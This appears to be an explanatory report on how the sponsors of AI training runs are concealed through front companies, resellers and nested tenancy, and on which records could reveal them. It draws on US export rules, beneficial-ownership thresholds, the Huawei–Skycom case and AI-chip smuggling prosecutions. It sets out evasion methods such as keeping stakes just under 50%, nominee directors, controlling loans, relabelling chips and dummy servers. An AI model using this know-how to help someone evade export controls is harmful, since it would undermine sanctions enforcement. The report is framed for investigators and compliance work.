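# Front companies, cloud resellers and layered tenancy: how the sponsor of an AI training run is hidden, and which records could reveal it

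## Who counts as training a model when several companies are involved

The sponsor of an AI training run is the organisation that orders the run, pays for it and ends up controlling the model. Some sponsors train on their own computers in their own buildings, which makes them easy to identify. Many others rent computers because the infrastructure has a large upfront cost, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of computing companies as intermediaries in AI regulation. A rented run may involve a landlord, a cloud company and one or two middlemen, each of which has contracts only with the companies next to it in the chain. A sponsor that wants to stay hidden can add a front company, which acts in its own name for someone whose role it conceals. A shell company, which has little or no business of its own, can serve as the front. An investigator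 who asks who is training the model can then get several true answers, most of which don't identify the sponsor.

### What a run needs and what it leaves behind

A large AI model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, software repeatedly feeds the model data, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly, over weeks or months. The arithmetic runs on AI chips, which *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), an accounting study of the industry, ranks as the most expensive item in an AI data centre. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most advanced runs used thousands to tens of thousands of chips, which had to be close together. Such a cluster needs a building with a lot of electricity, cooling and fast network connections. The run also needs training software, data, engineers who can restart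 the job when machines fail, and money. The workloads that concern Heim and colleagues cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

The main product of a training run is the final set of weights. During the run, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, so that a crash loses hours of work rather than months. The machines and the training software also write logs that record error rates, chip failures, and who logged in and when.

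A trained model is tiny compared with what went into making it. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The model can be sent abroad over a network while the chips stay where they are.

### The roles

The company that owns the chips may not be the one that operates the building. In colocation, the operator rents out space, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own computers. A cloud company rents out the computers themselves. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure do this along with many other things, while a neocloud's main business is renting out AI chips. In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets whole physical servers and installs and controls the software, so the cloud company can generally see less than it could with a service it manages itself. A reseller buys computing capacity from a provider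 and sells it to others under its own contract.

The customer's side also includes several roles: the tenant of record, whose name is on the account or lease; the engineering team that prepares the training job and keeps it running; the party that pays; and the party that holds the final weights.

That makes eight roles, and one company can fill them all. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) treats such roles as functions that an organisation may combine, not as a list of companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. A sponsor can hide because what looks like one role can also be split between two companies. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) describes an "infrastructure user" as a party that directly selects and uses the infrastructure.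 This description fits an open tenant, but when the sponsor is hidden, one company selects the servers and signs for them while another company's engineers use them.

### A chain of five companies

In an invented example, a company called Alder develops AI models and has its headquarters in a country under a US arms embargo. It wants to use 2,048 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, for three months. Birch, a small company that Alder set up abroad, signs a contract for them with Cedar, a reseller. Cedar bought the capacity from Dogwood, a neocloud that owns the chips and keeps them in a data hall belonging to Elm.

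| Company | Its part in the run | What it knows of the next company up |
|---|---|---|
| Elm | Operates the building, rents colocation space to Dogwood | Dogwood's name, its lease and the power it draws. Elm has no contract with Cedar and may never hear of it. |
| Dogwood | Owns the chips, rents them out as bare-metal servers | Cedar's name, its payments and which servers it took. Dogwood may know that Cedar resells without knowing to whom. |
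| Cedar | Resells Dogwood's capacity | Birch's registration papers, bank account, contact person and stated purpose. |
| Birch | Tenant of record, pays Cedar's invoices | Alder's instructions and Alder's money. A hired director may know only the person who gives the orders. |
| Alder | Supplies the engineers, bears the cost, keeps the weights | Nobody stands above it. |

The lower three companies, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm, may all be honest, since the arrangement does not require them to conspire. This kind of chain is called nested tenancy when a tenant rents capacity to another tenant whom the host may not know. Ordinary customers also buy computing this way when they go through a distributor.

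In this chain, Alder pays Birch, Birch pays Cedar, Cedar pays Dogwood and Dogwood pays Elm. But Alder's engineers can log in remotely to the servers in Elm's hall, using credentials that the cloud company or the reseller issued to Birch. Alder then has direct access to the servers, although it has no contract with whoever owns or houses them.

Heim and colleagues argue that a computing provider such as Dogwood has, at a minimum, billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. They think providers could probably develop ways to tell from such data whether a job is training a large model, and to measure how much computing it used. Providers could not learn finer details, such as the type of training data, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Even if Dogwood did all of this well, it would learn that someone is training a large model on servers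 billed to Cedar, which is useful but does not identify Alder, two companies further up the chain.

### Why the definition looks to payment and control

Each record in the chain supports a different answer. Elm's lease points to Dogwood, Dogwood's customer file to Cedar, and Cedar's to Birch. Alder could replace Birch with another company next month and lose very little, so a definition based on the name on the account would be of little use.

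The cost is harder for a sponsor to pass on. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip per hour, using 2,048 chips for 90 days costs about $8.8 million, which some organisation ultimately has to pay. Some organisation also has to end up in control of the weights, or the run served no purpose. A sponsor can disguise its payment and its control of the weights, but if it permanently transfers both roles to a front company, it is no longer the sponsor.

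"Pays" in the definition means ultimately bearing the cost, so Alder pays for the run even though Birch transfers the money to Cedar. "Controls" means having the power to decide who may run, copy, alter or release the model. Having a copy of the weights is not enough, because a thief may have one, and so may anyone who downloads a model that its developer has published. The sponsor must also have *ordered* the run, which distinguishes a client that commissions a model from a customer that buys a finished one.

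### Three hard cases

When a contract laboratory rents servers in its own name, prepares the training code, runs the job and delivers the weights to a client, every technical record identifies the laboratory, and most people would say that the laboratory trained the model. The client is still the sponsor, because it ordered the work, paid for it and controls the result. If the laboratory gave the client a discount in return for keeping a copy of the model that the laboratory may use freely, both are sponsors, because the laboratory bore part of the cost and shares control. If the laboratory trained the model on its own account and found a buyer afterwards, the laboratory was the sponsor.

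US regulators now treat such arrangements similarly. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, warned foreign companies against training certain models "for or on behalf of" companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the warning concerned models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips also covers customers that train or provide models for such companies, as the law firm Katten notes in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The words "or provide" seem to cover a finished model sold after training, which the definition of a sponsor would not.

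A joint venture is harder to classify. Two developers set up a company, each puts in half the money, and the new company rents the servers. If the venture's own board decides what happens to the model, the venture is the sponsor, and naming either parent alone would be misleading. If both parents receive the weights and may use them as they please, both are sponsors. An agreement might also give one parent the weights and the other a share of the revenue. The first parent is then the sponsor and the second is closer to an investor, though they paid the same amount. The answer depends on the agreement between the parents, which neither Dogwood nor Elm would ordinarily have reason to see.

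The third case is a fund that pays for a run and never receives the weights. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* gives investors a separate role as "capital actors", which finance AI firms and take ownership stakes in them. On that view the fund is a financier, and the sponsor is the developer that ordered the run and keeps the model, even if the fund paid every invoice directly. This stretches the definition of a sponsor slightly, because one organisation pays and another has control, and control decides which is the sponsor. An investigator who traced only the payments would name the wrong organisation. The answer changes if a side agreement lets the fund demand the weights or choose who gets them, because the fund then has control as well. If the fund is passing on money from another organisation that will receive the model, it has the same role as Birch.

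### US chip controls and the reasons to hide

BIS decides whether an advanced chip needs a licence based on how powerful the chip is, where it is going and who will have it. It measures power by total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (a multiplication followed by an addition, counted in trillions per second), times the bit length of the operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832. Alder's 2,048 chips have a combined TPP of about 32 million, well above the 12 million at which the November 2026 rule begins to apply.

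The rules classify destinations using lists of countries. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* bases the group's membership on State Department notices. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that US export controls count Hong Kong as part of China. The chip rules name Macau in addition to the group.

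The first restriction on recipients is the Entity List, where BIS places organisations it reasonably believes are involved in, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved in, activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A supplier needs a licence to send these organisations the goods specified in their entries. BIS can also list an address without a name, for instance when several listed organisations share it or when BIS doesn't know who is there. Listing addresses helps because organisations can easily change their names.

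The second test of the recipient is where it is headquartered. A company needs a licence for advanced chips, wherever it wants to install them, if it or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, as BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restates. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to users in China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions, but kept the presumption of denial for a Chinese company's operations in third countries. This can look odd, because a Chinese company may face stricter review for these chips abroad than in China.

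BIS added a licence requirement for Malaysia as a destination only in November 2026. For a server delivered there in the months before, much depended on the buyer and its owner. A local company with a local parent could have the server, but the local subsidiary of a Chinese group needed a licence that BIS was inclined to refuse, even for the same chip in the same building. A buyer that used a front company to keep its parent out of the paperwork could therefore get hardware it would otherwise have had to do without.

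Renting chips was long treated differently from buying them. BIS once advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export regulations, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In the mid-2020s, according to National Law Review, companies headquartered in China appeared free to rent abroad the chips they could not lawfully buy, although BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already prohibited this. If Alder rented chips in 2025, it may reasonably have believed that it had nothing to hide from BIS.

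It might still have used Birch. Competitors can infer from a large chip order that a new model is coming and roughly how big it will be, and suppliers can see how badly the customer needs them. Heim and colleagues also describe the most advanced models as highly attractive to cyber attackers, and they want protection to cover a model's architecture, algorithms and training data as well as its weights. A developer worried about such attacks has reason to keep even the location of its servers secret. So a bland company name on a server lease proves little by itself. The company's answer when a supplier or an authorized agency asked whom it was acting for matters more.

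## Legal owners, beneficial owners and the Huawei–Skycom case

In the invented example, Birch, the company that rented servers for Alder, has an owner on paper. To find out whether Birch acts for someone else, an investigator has to distinguish three things that people confuse in everyday speech.

The legal owner of a share is the person or company named in the register of shareholders. The beneficial owner is the person or organisation that actually owns or controls the company, whoever the register names. Anti-money-laundering laws generally define the term more narrowly, to cover only human beings, so that a chain of companies has to end in a person the police can question. Control is the power to decide matters such as who sits on the company's board, what it spends and which contracts it signs. This power usually comes from the votes attached to shares, but it can also come from a contract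 or a debt. If a lawyer holds all of Birch's shares in trust for Alder and votes as Alder instructs, the lawyer is the legal owner, while Alder is the beneficial owner and controls Birch.

### Tests at 25% and 50%

Anti-money-laundering laws commonly set the threshold for beneficial ownership at either "25% or more" or "more than 25%" of a company. They usually also cover people who control the company by other means. When nobody qualifies, the company often has to name a senior manager instead, so if five friends own 20% each, a bank may learn only a director's name.

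The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a sanctions list of people and companies whose property Americans must freeze. If listed parties together own 50% or more of another company, Americans must also freeze that company's property, even if it is not listed itself.

BIS long applied Entity List restrictions only to the parties it named. A legally distinct subsidiary therefore escaped the restrictions on its parent, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. The BIS affiliates rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more, directly or through other companies. Stakes are added together, so two listed parties holding 30% and 20% bring a company under the rule. BIS modelled the test on OFAC's, which also depends on ownership rather than control. The rule does not cover US companies, even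 those with a listed majority owner. If a company's listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to the company, even if the owner subject to them has the smaller stake, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). An exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out the size of the stake or apply for a licence.

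The rule operated for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on rare earth exports. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 and left the rule's text unchanged. The licence requirements will return when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises exporters that they must still look into unclear part-ownership during the suspension. The suspension has a limited effect on advanced AI chips because a separate test, based on where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, remains in force.

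### One chain, three answers

Suppose Alder is on the Entity List, nobody in the chain is on OFAC's list, and Birch and a holding company called Hazel are outside the United States.

| Company | Shareholders |
|---|---|
| Birch | Hazel 50%, Ms Reed 30%, Mr Marsh 20% |
| Hazel | Alder 50%, five unrelated investors 10% each |
| Alder | Its founder 80%, employees 20% |

A bank that applies the 25% test multiplies the stakes along each path. Alder's founder has 80% of 50% of 50%, or 20% of Birch, which is below the threshold. Each of Hazel's small investors has 5%. Only Ms Reed, with 30%, counts as a beneficial owner by size of stake, and she may not know what Birch does with its servers.

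OFAC's test finds no sanctioned owner anywhere, so Birch is free to trade as far as the 50% sanctions rule goes.

The affiliates rule, if it were in force, would give a third answer. It applies down the chain one company at a time and does not multiply the percentages. Alder owns 50% of Hazel, so the rule covers Hazel. Hazel owns 50% of Birch, so the rule covers Birch as well, although Alder's economic share of Birch is only 25%. If Hazel sold one percentage point of Birch to Mr Marsh, its stake would fall to 49% and the rule would no longer cover Birch, although Alder's economic share would fall only to 24.5%.

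### Control without shares

Alder could also sell its half of Hazel to a former employee. Its stake in Birch would then be zero under all three tests, but it could still control Birch in several ways.

A loan is probably the simplest way for Alder to control Birch. If Alder lends Birch the $8.8 million for the servers, can demand it back at any time and can veto every large contract, Birch has to do what Alder wants. Birch may not publish accounts, but if it does, Alder appears in them as a creditor.

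A nominee holds a position or an asset on another's behalf. A nominee shareholder is the legal owner of shares and has agreed, usually in a private deed, to pass on the dividends and vote as instructed. A nominee director sits on the board and follows someone else's instructions, sometimes after signing an undated resignation letter that the real decision-maker can use at any time. Such arrangements are lawful in many countries and often routine. Singapore, for instance, requires every company to have a director who lives there, so foreign owners commonly hire one from a firm that supplies nominee directors.

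Alder could also control Birch through contracts, such as an option to buy all of Birch's shares for one dollar and a service agreement that lets Alder's engineers run Birch's operations. Many Chinese internet companies listed in New York openly use similar contracts to control businesses that foreigners are not allowed to own.

Regulators still have a reason to count shares, because an exporter can check a percentage against documents and know whether it needs a licence. To judge "control", the exporter would have to interpret papers that the customer may not hand over. National Law Review notes that board seats or management rights without a 50% stake do not automatically bring a company under the affiliates rule, though they may justify a closer look. A sponsor who has read the rule can therefore keep its stake below 50% and change nothing else.

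### How Huawei sold Skycom to Canicula

The case against the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei shows how such a sale can look on paper. Prosecutors and reporters documented the ownership arrangements unusually well, though the case does not involve AI training.

Skycom was a Hong Kong company that mainly did business in Iran. Much of what is known about it comes from a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of September 2021 with Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder. In February 2007 a Huawei subsidiary called Hua Ying owned all of Skycom. That November, Hua Ying transferred the shares to Canicula Holdings, which Huawei also controlled. Meng was Hua Ying's company secretary at the time, and three months later she joined Skycom's board.

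Canicula was a holding company registered in Mauritius, according to a Reuters investigation published in the Taipei Times (2019). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2020) described the buyer as a purported third party. The statement of facts supports the claim that Huawei controlled the buyer, but it does not show who funded the purchase because it gives neither a price nor a source of money.

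After the sale, Huawei could truthfully say that Hua Ying no longer held the shares. Anyone who applied a percentage test to Skycom would have found that Canicula, a company in Mauritius, owned 100% of it. They would then have had to find out who owned or controlled Canicula to identify Skycom's beneficial owner.

### What Huawei told its banks

In December 2012 and January 2013, Reuters and other news organisations reported that Skycom had offered embargoed American computer equipment in Iran and had close ties to Huawei. When the banks asked Huawei for an explanation, its employees replied that Skycom was a local business partner and had not used its accounts at those banks for Iranian transactions.

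On 22 August 2013 Meng met a senior banker in Hong Kong and gave a presentation in Chinese, with an interpreter. *Huawei CFO attacks HSBC in new bid to dismiss U.S. extradition order* (Barrett, 2020) identifies the bank as HSBC. Meng called the relationship with Skycom "normal business cooperation" and told the banker that Huawei had once been a shareholder but had sold all its shares. In the statement of facts she accepted that she had known these claims were untrue. She also had a computer file of suggested talking points that closely matched the claims. HSBC asked for an English version of the slides, received a paper copy in September and kept Huawei as a client.

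Between 2010 and 2014, about $100 million of Skycom's dollar transactions passed through HSBC and cleared in the United States. At least some of them supported work in Iran in breach of US sanctions.

The bank had asked the customer and was satisfied with the answer, but it learned more from payments. Ralph Nash, a former HSBC compliance executive, testified in October 2026 that the bank noticed in 2016 that Huawei was using an agency to pay staff and contractors in Iran and other sanctioned countries in dollars. HSBC demanded a written promise to stop, which Huawei did not sign until mid-2017. That summer, HSBC decided to end the relationship. World Journal's *華為被控隱瞞與伊朗業務往來 前匯豐高層作證這麼說…* reports his testimony.

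### The evidence that Huawei ran Skycom

Prosecutors did not have to rest their case on the share register. The statement of facts contains several other links.

| Kind of record | Link between Huawei and Skycom |
|---|---|
| Board | The directors were Huawei employees, before and after Meng's time there (February 2008 to April 2009). |
| Management | Skycom's country manager worked for Huawei, and Huawei made all significant business decisions. |
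| E-mail | Skycom's staff used addresses that ended in huawei.com. |
| Contracts | Huawei employees negotiated on Skycom's behalf with a British agency that supplied engineers in Iran. |
| Payments | Huawei paid that agency at least $7.5 million from Skycom's accounts, in about 80 transfers. |
| Internal papers | In August 2012 Huawei had Skycom on a list of "other Huawei subsidiaries". |

Reuters reported in January 2019 that three Chinese people had signing rights over the Iranian bank accounts of both Huawei and Skycom. At the 2026 trial, a Tehran-born engineer testified that he had worked for Huawei on projects for the Iranian government while Skycom was formally his employer, according to Law360's *Skycom Engineer Says Huawei Was His Real Boss In Iran*.

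Most of these links could be innocent on their own. A sales agent may use the e-mail domain of the company whose products it sells, and Meng's talking points called Skycom "mainly an agent for Huawei". A minority investor may appoint directors. But an independent agent would be unlikely to let another company choose its whole board, run its business and spend from its bank accounts. Contracts and payments are perhaps the most useful evidence of who sponsors a training run, because a front company cannot do its work without them.

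A front company can also be replaced. According to documents that Reuters obtained in 2020, summarised in Silicon UK's *Huawei Allegedly Hid Iran Business After CFO Report*, Huawei changed Skycom's managers, closed its Tehran office and formed another business in Iran to take over contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Huawei declined to comment on that report. Skycom had ceased to exist by 2017.

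### Denials and verdict

In early 2019 Huawei still said that Skycom and Canicula were independent of it. Meng's lawyers, who were fighting her extradition from Canada, called the American evidence "grossly inaccurate" in 2020 and argued that HSBC had known the risk it was taking. Huawei pleaded not guilty.

In her 2021 agreement, Meng accepted that the statement of facts was true to the best of her information and belief and promised never to contradict it, but she did not plead guilty. A judge dismissed the charges against her in 2022. The admissions were hers, not the company's, but jurors in Huawei's trial heard them read aloud, according to MLex's *US jury hears Huawei finance chief's bank fraud admission at company's trial*.

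That trial began in Brooklyn in September 2026. The defence argued that the banks all knew Huawei operated in Iran, accepted the risk and competed for its business (The Business Times, *Huawei says US put 'sinister spin' on business activities*). Huawei's lawyers showed jurors a large collection of documents to support this. A former HSBC executive had testified that, after Meng's assurances, he believed the business in Iran was above board (Bishop, 2026, *Ex-HSBC Exec Tells Jury Huawei CFO Vouched For Iran Biz*). This was a serious defence, because Huawei could hardly have deceived banks that knew the truth. But it concerned what the banks knew, so it could have succeeded even if Huawei ran every part of Skycom.

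On 24 November 2026 the jury found Huawei guilty on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and sanctions violations, and acquitted it of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice. The Business Times' *Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business* (2026) reports that the company expects to appeal and that sentencing is due on 14 September 2027. Three Huawei subsidiaries were also defendants, but only Huawei was convicted on the bank-fraud and Iran counts, according to the list of counts in Blaze Media's *Chinese tech giant federally convicted of defrauding US* (2026). Huawei called the charges it was convicted on "without legal or factual merit" in a statement quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *US jury convicts Huawei in fraud and trade secrets case*.

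The main accusation, that Huawei deceived banks about its business in Iran, is now a finding of a trial court, subject to appeal. Because juries do not give reasons for their verdicts, the verdict does not confirm each item of evidence separately.

### What company registers disclose

Reuters reporters traced Skycom's ties to Huawei through corporate filings and other documents in Iran and Syria. Many governments have since required companies to report their beneficial owners, but they seldom make this information public.

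| Place | What anyone can look up | Stake at which companies report a beneficial owner | Who may see the beneficial owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Directors and shareholders, for a fee | More than 25% | Authorities |
| Malaysia | Directors and shareholders, for a fee | 20% or more | Authorities |
| British Virgin Islands | Directors' names, for a fee | 10% or more | Authorities, with wider access planned for 2026 |
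| Cayman Islands | Directors' names, for a fee | 25% or more | Authorities, and since 2025 some outsiders |
| United States | Depends on the state; Delaware publishes no list of shareholders | 25% or more, for foreign companies only | Authorities |

All five systems also cover people who control a company without a large stake, so a truthful filing by Birch would name whoever directs it through Alder's loan. However, Birch supplies the information itself. An official may catch a lie by comparing the filing with Birch's bank records, but would need a reason to do so.

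Singapore, where the cloud company Megaspeed is based, tightened its rules on nominees in June 2025. Companies there must now tell the registrar which directors and shareholders are nominees and for whom they act. The public can see that a director is a nominee, but only the authorities can see the name of the person behind the director. A supplier can therefore check whether a new customer has a nominee director and, if so, ask whom that director represents.

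Malaysia's system dates from April 2024. The British Virgin Islands began requiring companies to file their beneficial owners and shareholders with the registrar in January 2025, and gave existing companies until the start of 2026. Its government planned to open part of this information to people with a legitimate interest, such as investigating money laundering. The Cayman Islands introduced similar access in February 2025 for journalists, researchers and others who can justify a request.

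The United States, by contrast, has narrowed its reporting requirement. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, millions of small companies were due to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, including those with foreign owners, and kept the duty only for foreign companies that register to do business in an American state. After that change, Alder could have set up Birch in Delaware without reporting itself or its founder to FinCEN.

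## Buying chips through front companies: what the prosecutions show

Alder rented its chips. A Chinese developer that would rather own them has to tell the seller which organisation will use the machines, known in export law as the end user, and in which country. Until November 2026, a buyer who falsely named a local customer in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand could get the machines out of the United States without the licence required for a sale to China. Since August 2025, US prosecutors have brought a series of cases about such false names.

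Much of the conduct described in these cases is still only alleged. An indictment or a criminal complaint sets out what prosecutors believe they can prove, and a guilty plea is an admission only by the defendant who enters it.

| Case | Buyer on paper | False papers | Route | Standing of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida, November 2025 | Janford, a Tampa company | Fake contracts, false destinations | Malaysia and Thailand | Alleged |
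| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas, December 2025 | Hao Global, a Houston-area company | A US end user, later a Thai one; false shipping descriptions | Singapore to Hong Kong; later shipments to Canada | Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty; two other men pleaded not guilty |
| Super Micro servers, New York, March 2026 | "Company-1" in Southeast Asia | Company-1 as end user, false leases | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | One defendant pleaded guilty, one pleaded not guilty, one is at large |
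| Zheng, Kelly and English, March 2026 | Two companies in Thailand | Signed certificates that ruled out China | Thailand; neither order went through | Alleged |
| Earthmade Computer, California, September 2026 | Earthmade | End users in Malaysia and Singapore | Malaysia and Singapore | Alleged |

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that five such prosecutions had together produced guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence by 1 December 2026. It does not specify which cases the judgments or the ruling came from.

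### Companies with no money of their own

According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), two of the four defendants owned Janford Realtor, a company that never took part in a property deal, and used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips. Fortune (2025), citing the indictment, reports that they allegedly looked for customers in China first and then placed the orders through Janford and another US company. A third defendant supplied chips through his own electronics business in Alabama.

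The indictment describes four exports. The first two allegedly took 400 A100s, an older chip than the H100, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. The Justice Department says the group received more than $3.89 million by wire from China and never applied for a licence.

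The Texas case is better established, because Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025. The company had been inactive since it was founded in 2014. When it began buying chips in October 2024, it operated from a vacant office suite with a false address, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Its first order was a $10.8 million purchase of 60 baseboards, which are circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips.

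The Wire China reconstructed the deals from court papers. The seller was Lenovo, which supplies Nvidia chips to other businesses. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. The shipping papers listed them as computer servers. Lenovo says Hsu falsified his identity and his paperwork, and nothing in the court documents indicates that it took part in the scheme.

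For the second order, Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit on 2,400 chips priced at $55.6 million. A company with hardly any assets can't place an order of that size with its own money. Over the whole scheme, Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wires that originated in China, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

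Fortune Global may also have been acting for someone else. Wang Lei is its sole owner on paper, but The Wire China found that its website was registered with an e-mail address belonging to Shengda, a Shenzhen logistics company, and that one of Fortune Global's suppliers had called it a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings. As with Skycom, the share register and the other records point to different owners. Shengda's possible ownership is a reporter's inference, and no court has ruled on it.

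Commerce Department agents stopped part of the second order in Atlanta in February 2025. Hsu then turned to a network of warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that workers there, under Fanyue Gong, covered Nvidia's labels with the name of a fake company, SANDKYAN, and that the shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Investigators say the relabelled goods went to Canada, probably on their way to China. Hsu admitted to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of chips. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth got through.

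### Declared customers in Southeast Asia

Earthmade Computer, by contrast, was a computer seller. Its owner, Greg Lui, allegedly bought servers from US manufacturers, gave them documents naming permitted users in Malaysia and Singapore, and had freight companies forward the servers to China. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order in the indictment, worth about $7.6 million, for 27 servers with H100s. A packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, and they apparently did go there. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged partners wrote to a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

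Two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, according to Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. A freight company would not normally pay for the servers it carries. A complaint from August 2025, announced by the Justice Department (2025), alleges that two Chinese nationals named Geng and Yang also used a route from California through Malaysia.

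The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro, a Californian manufacturer. The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* says that Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", which servers to order. The servers, often assembled in the United States, went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

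Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China during a few weeks in April and May 2025. It gives no figure for diversion in other periods, though some news reports treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled goods. The department does not name Company-1 or the customers. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Company-1 was a Thai intermediary and that the servers went to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

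In the other cases an outsider lied to the seller, but in this indictment prosecutors accuse people inside the manufacturer of deceiving their own compliance department. That department put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a reading of the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and Chang found a "friendly" auditor. Chang also allegedly helped to produce false leases meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. A call to the supposed landlord might have shown whether the leases were real.

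Auditors who visited in August 2025 recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say these were dummies, non-working copies of machines already in China. In December, before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them to the dummies.

Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no scheme, but it doesn't prove what Liaw or Chang knew. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang is at large. Supermicro is not a defendant, as it pointed out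 in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), and its chief executive has said that the men deceived the company too.

### Charges in Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore does not enforce US export controls as such, so its prosecutors brought fraud charges instead. In February 2025 they charged two Singaporeans and a Chinese national with lying to server suppliers about where the machines would end up, in transactions worth about $390 million. The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, and the government said at the time that it did not know whether they had stayed there. The court adjourned the case more than once during 2025 while police continued their enquiries. The charges remain allegations. To secure a conviction, prosecutors would not have to establish where the servers are now, because the offence is the false statement to the supplier.

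Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They say 74 of the servers entered China. Nvidia employees were reportedly among the accused (Dent 2026, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*).

### How investigators found out

Only the Thai orders seem to have failed because a supplier checked the customer. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, who said he represented a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, of which 600 contained controlled chips. He signed certificates that the equipment was not for China and paid more than $20 million towards the order. During a compliance review he added his two alleged partners to the e-mails, and one of them, Stanley Yi Zheng, had ties to China that raised concern. Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170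 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* (2026) reports that the sale stopped because the chip maker could not verify a legitimate user in Thailand. In April 2024 English tried to order 500 servers for a different Thai company, but failed again.

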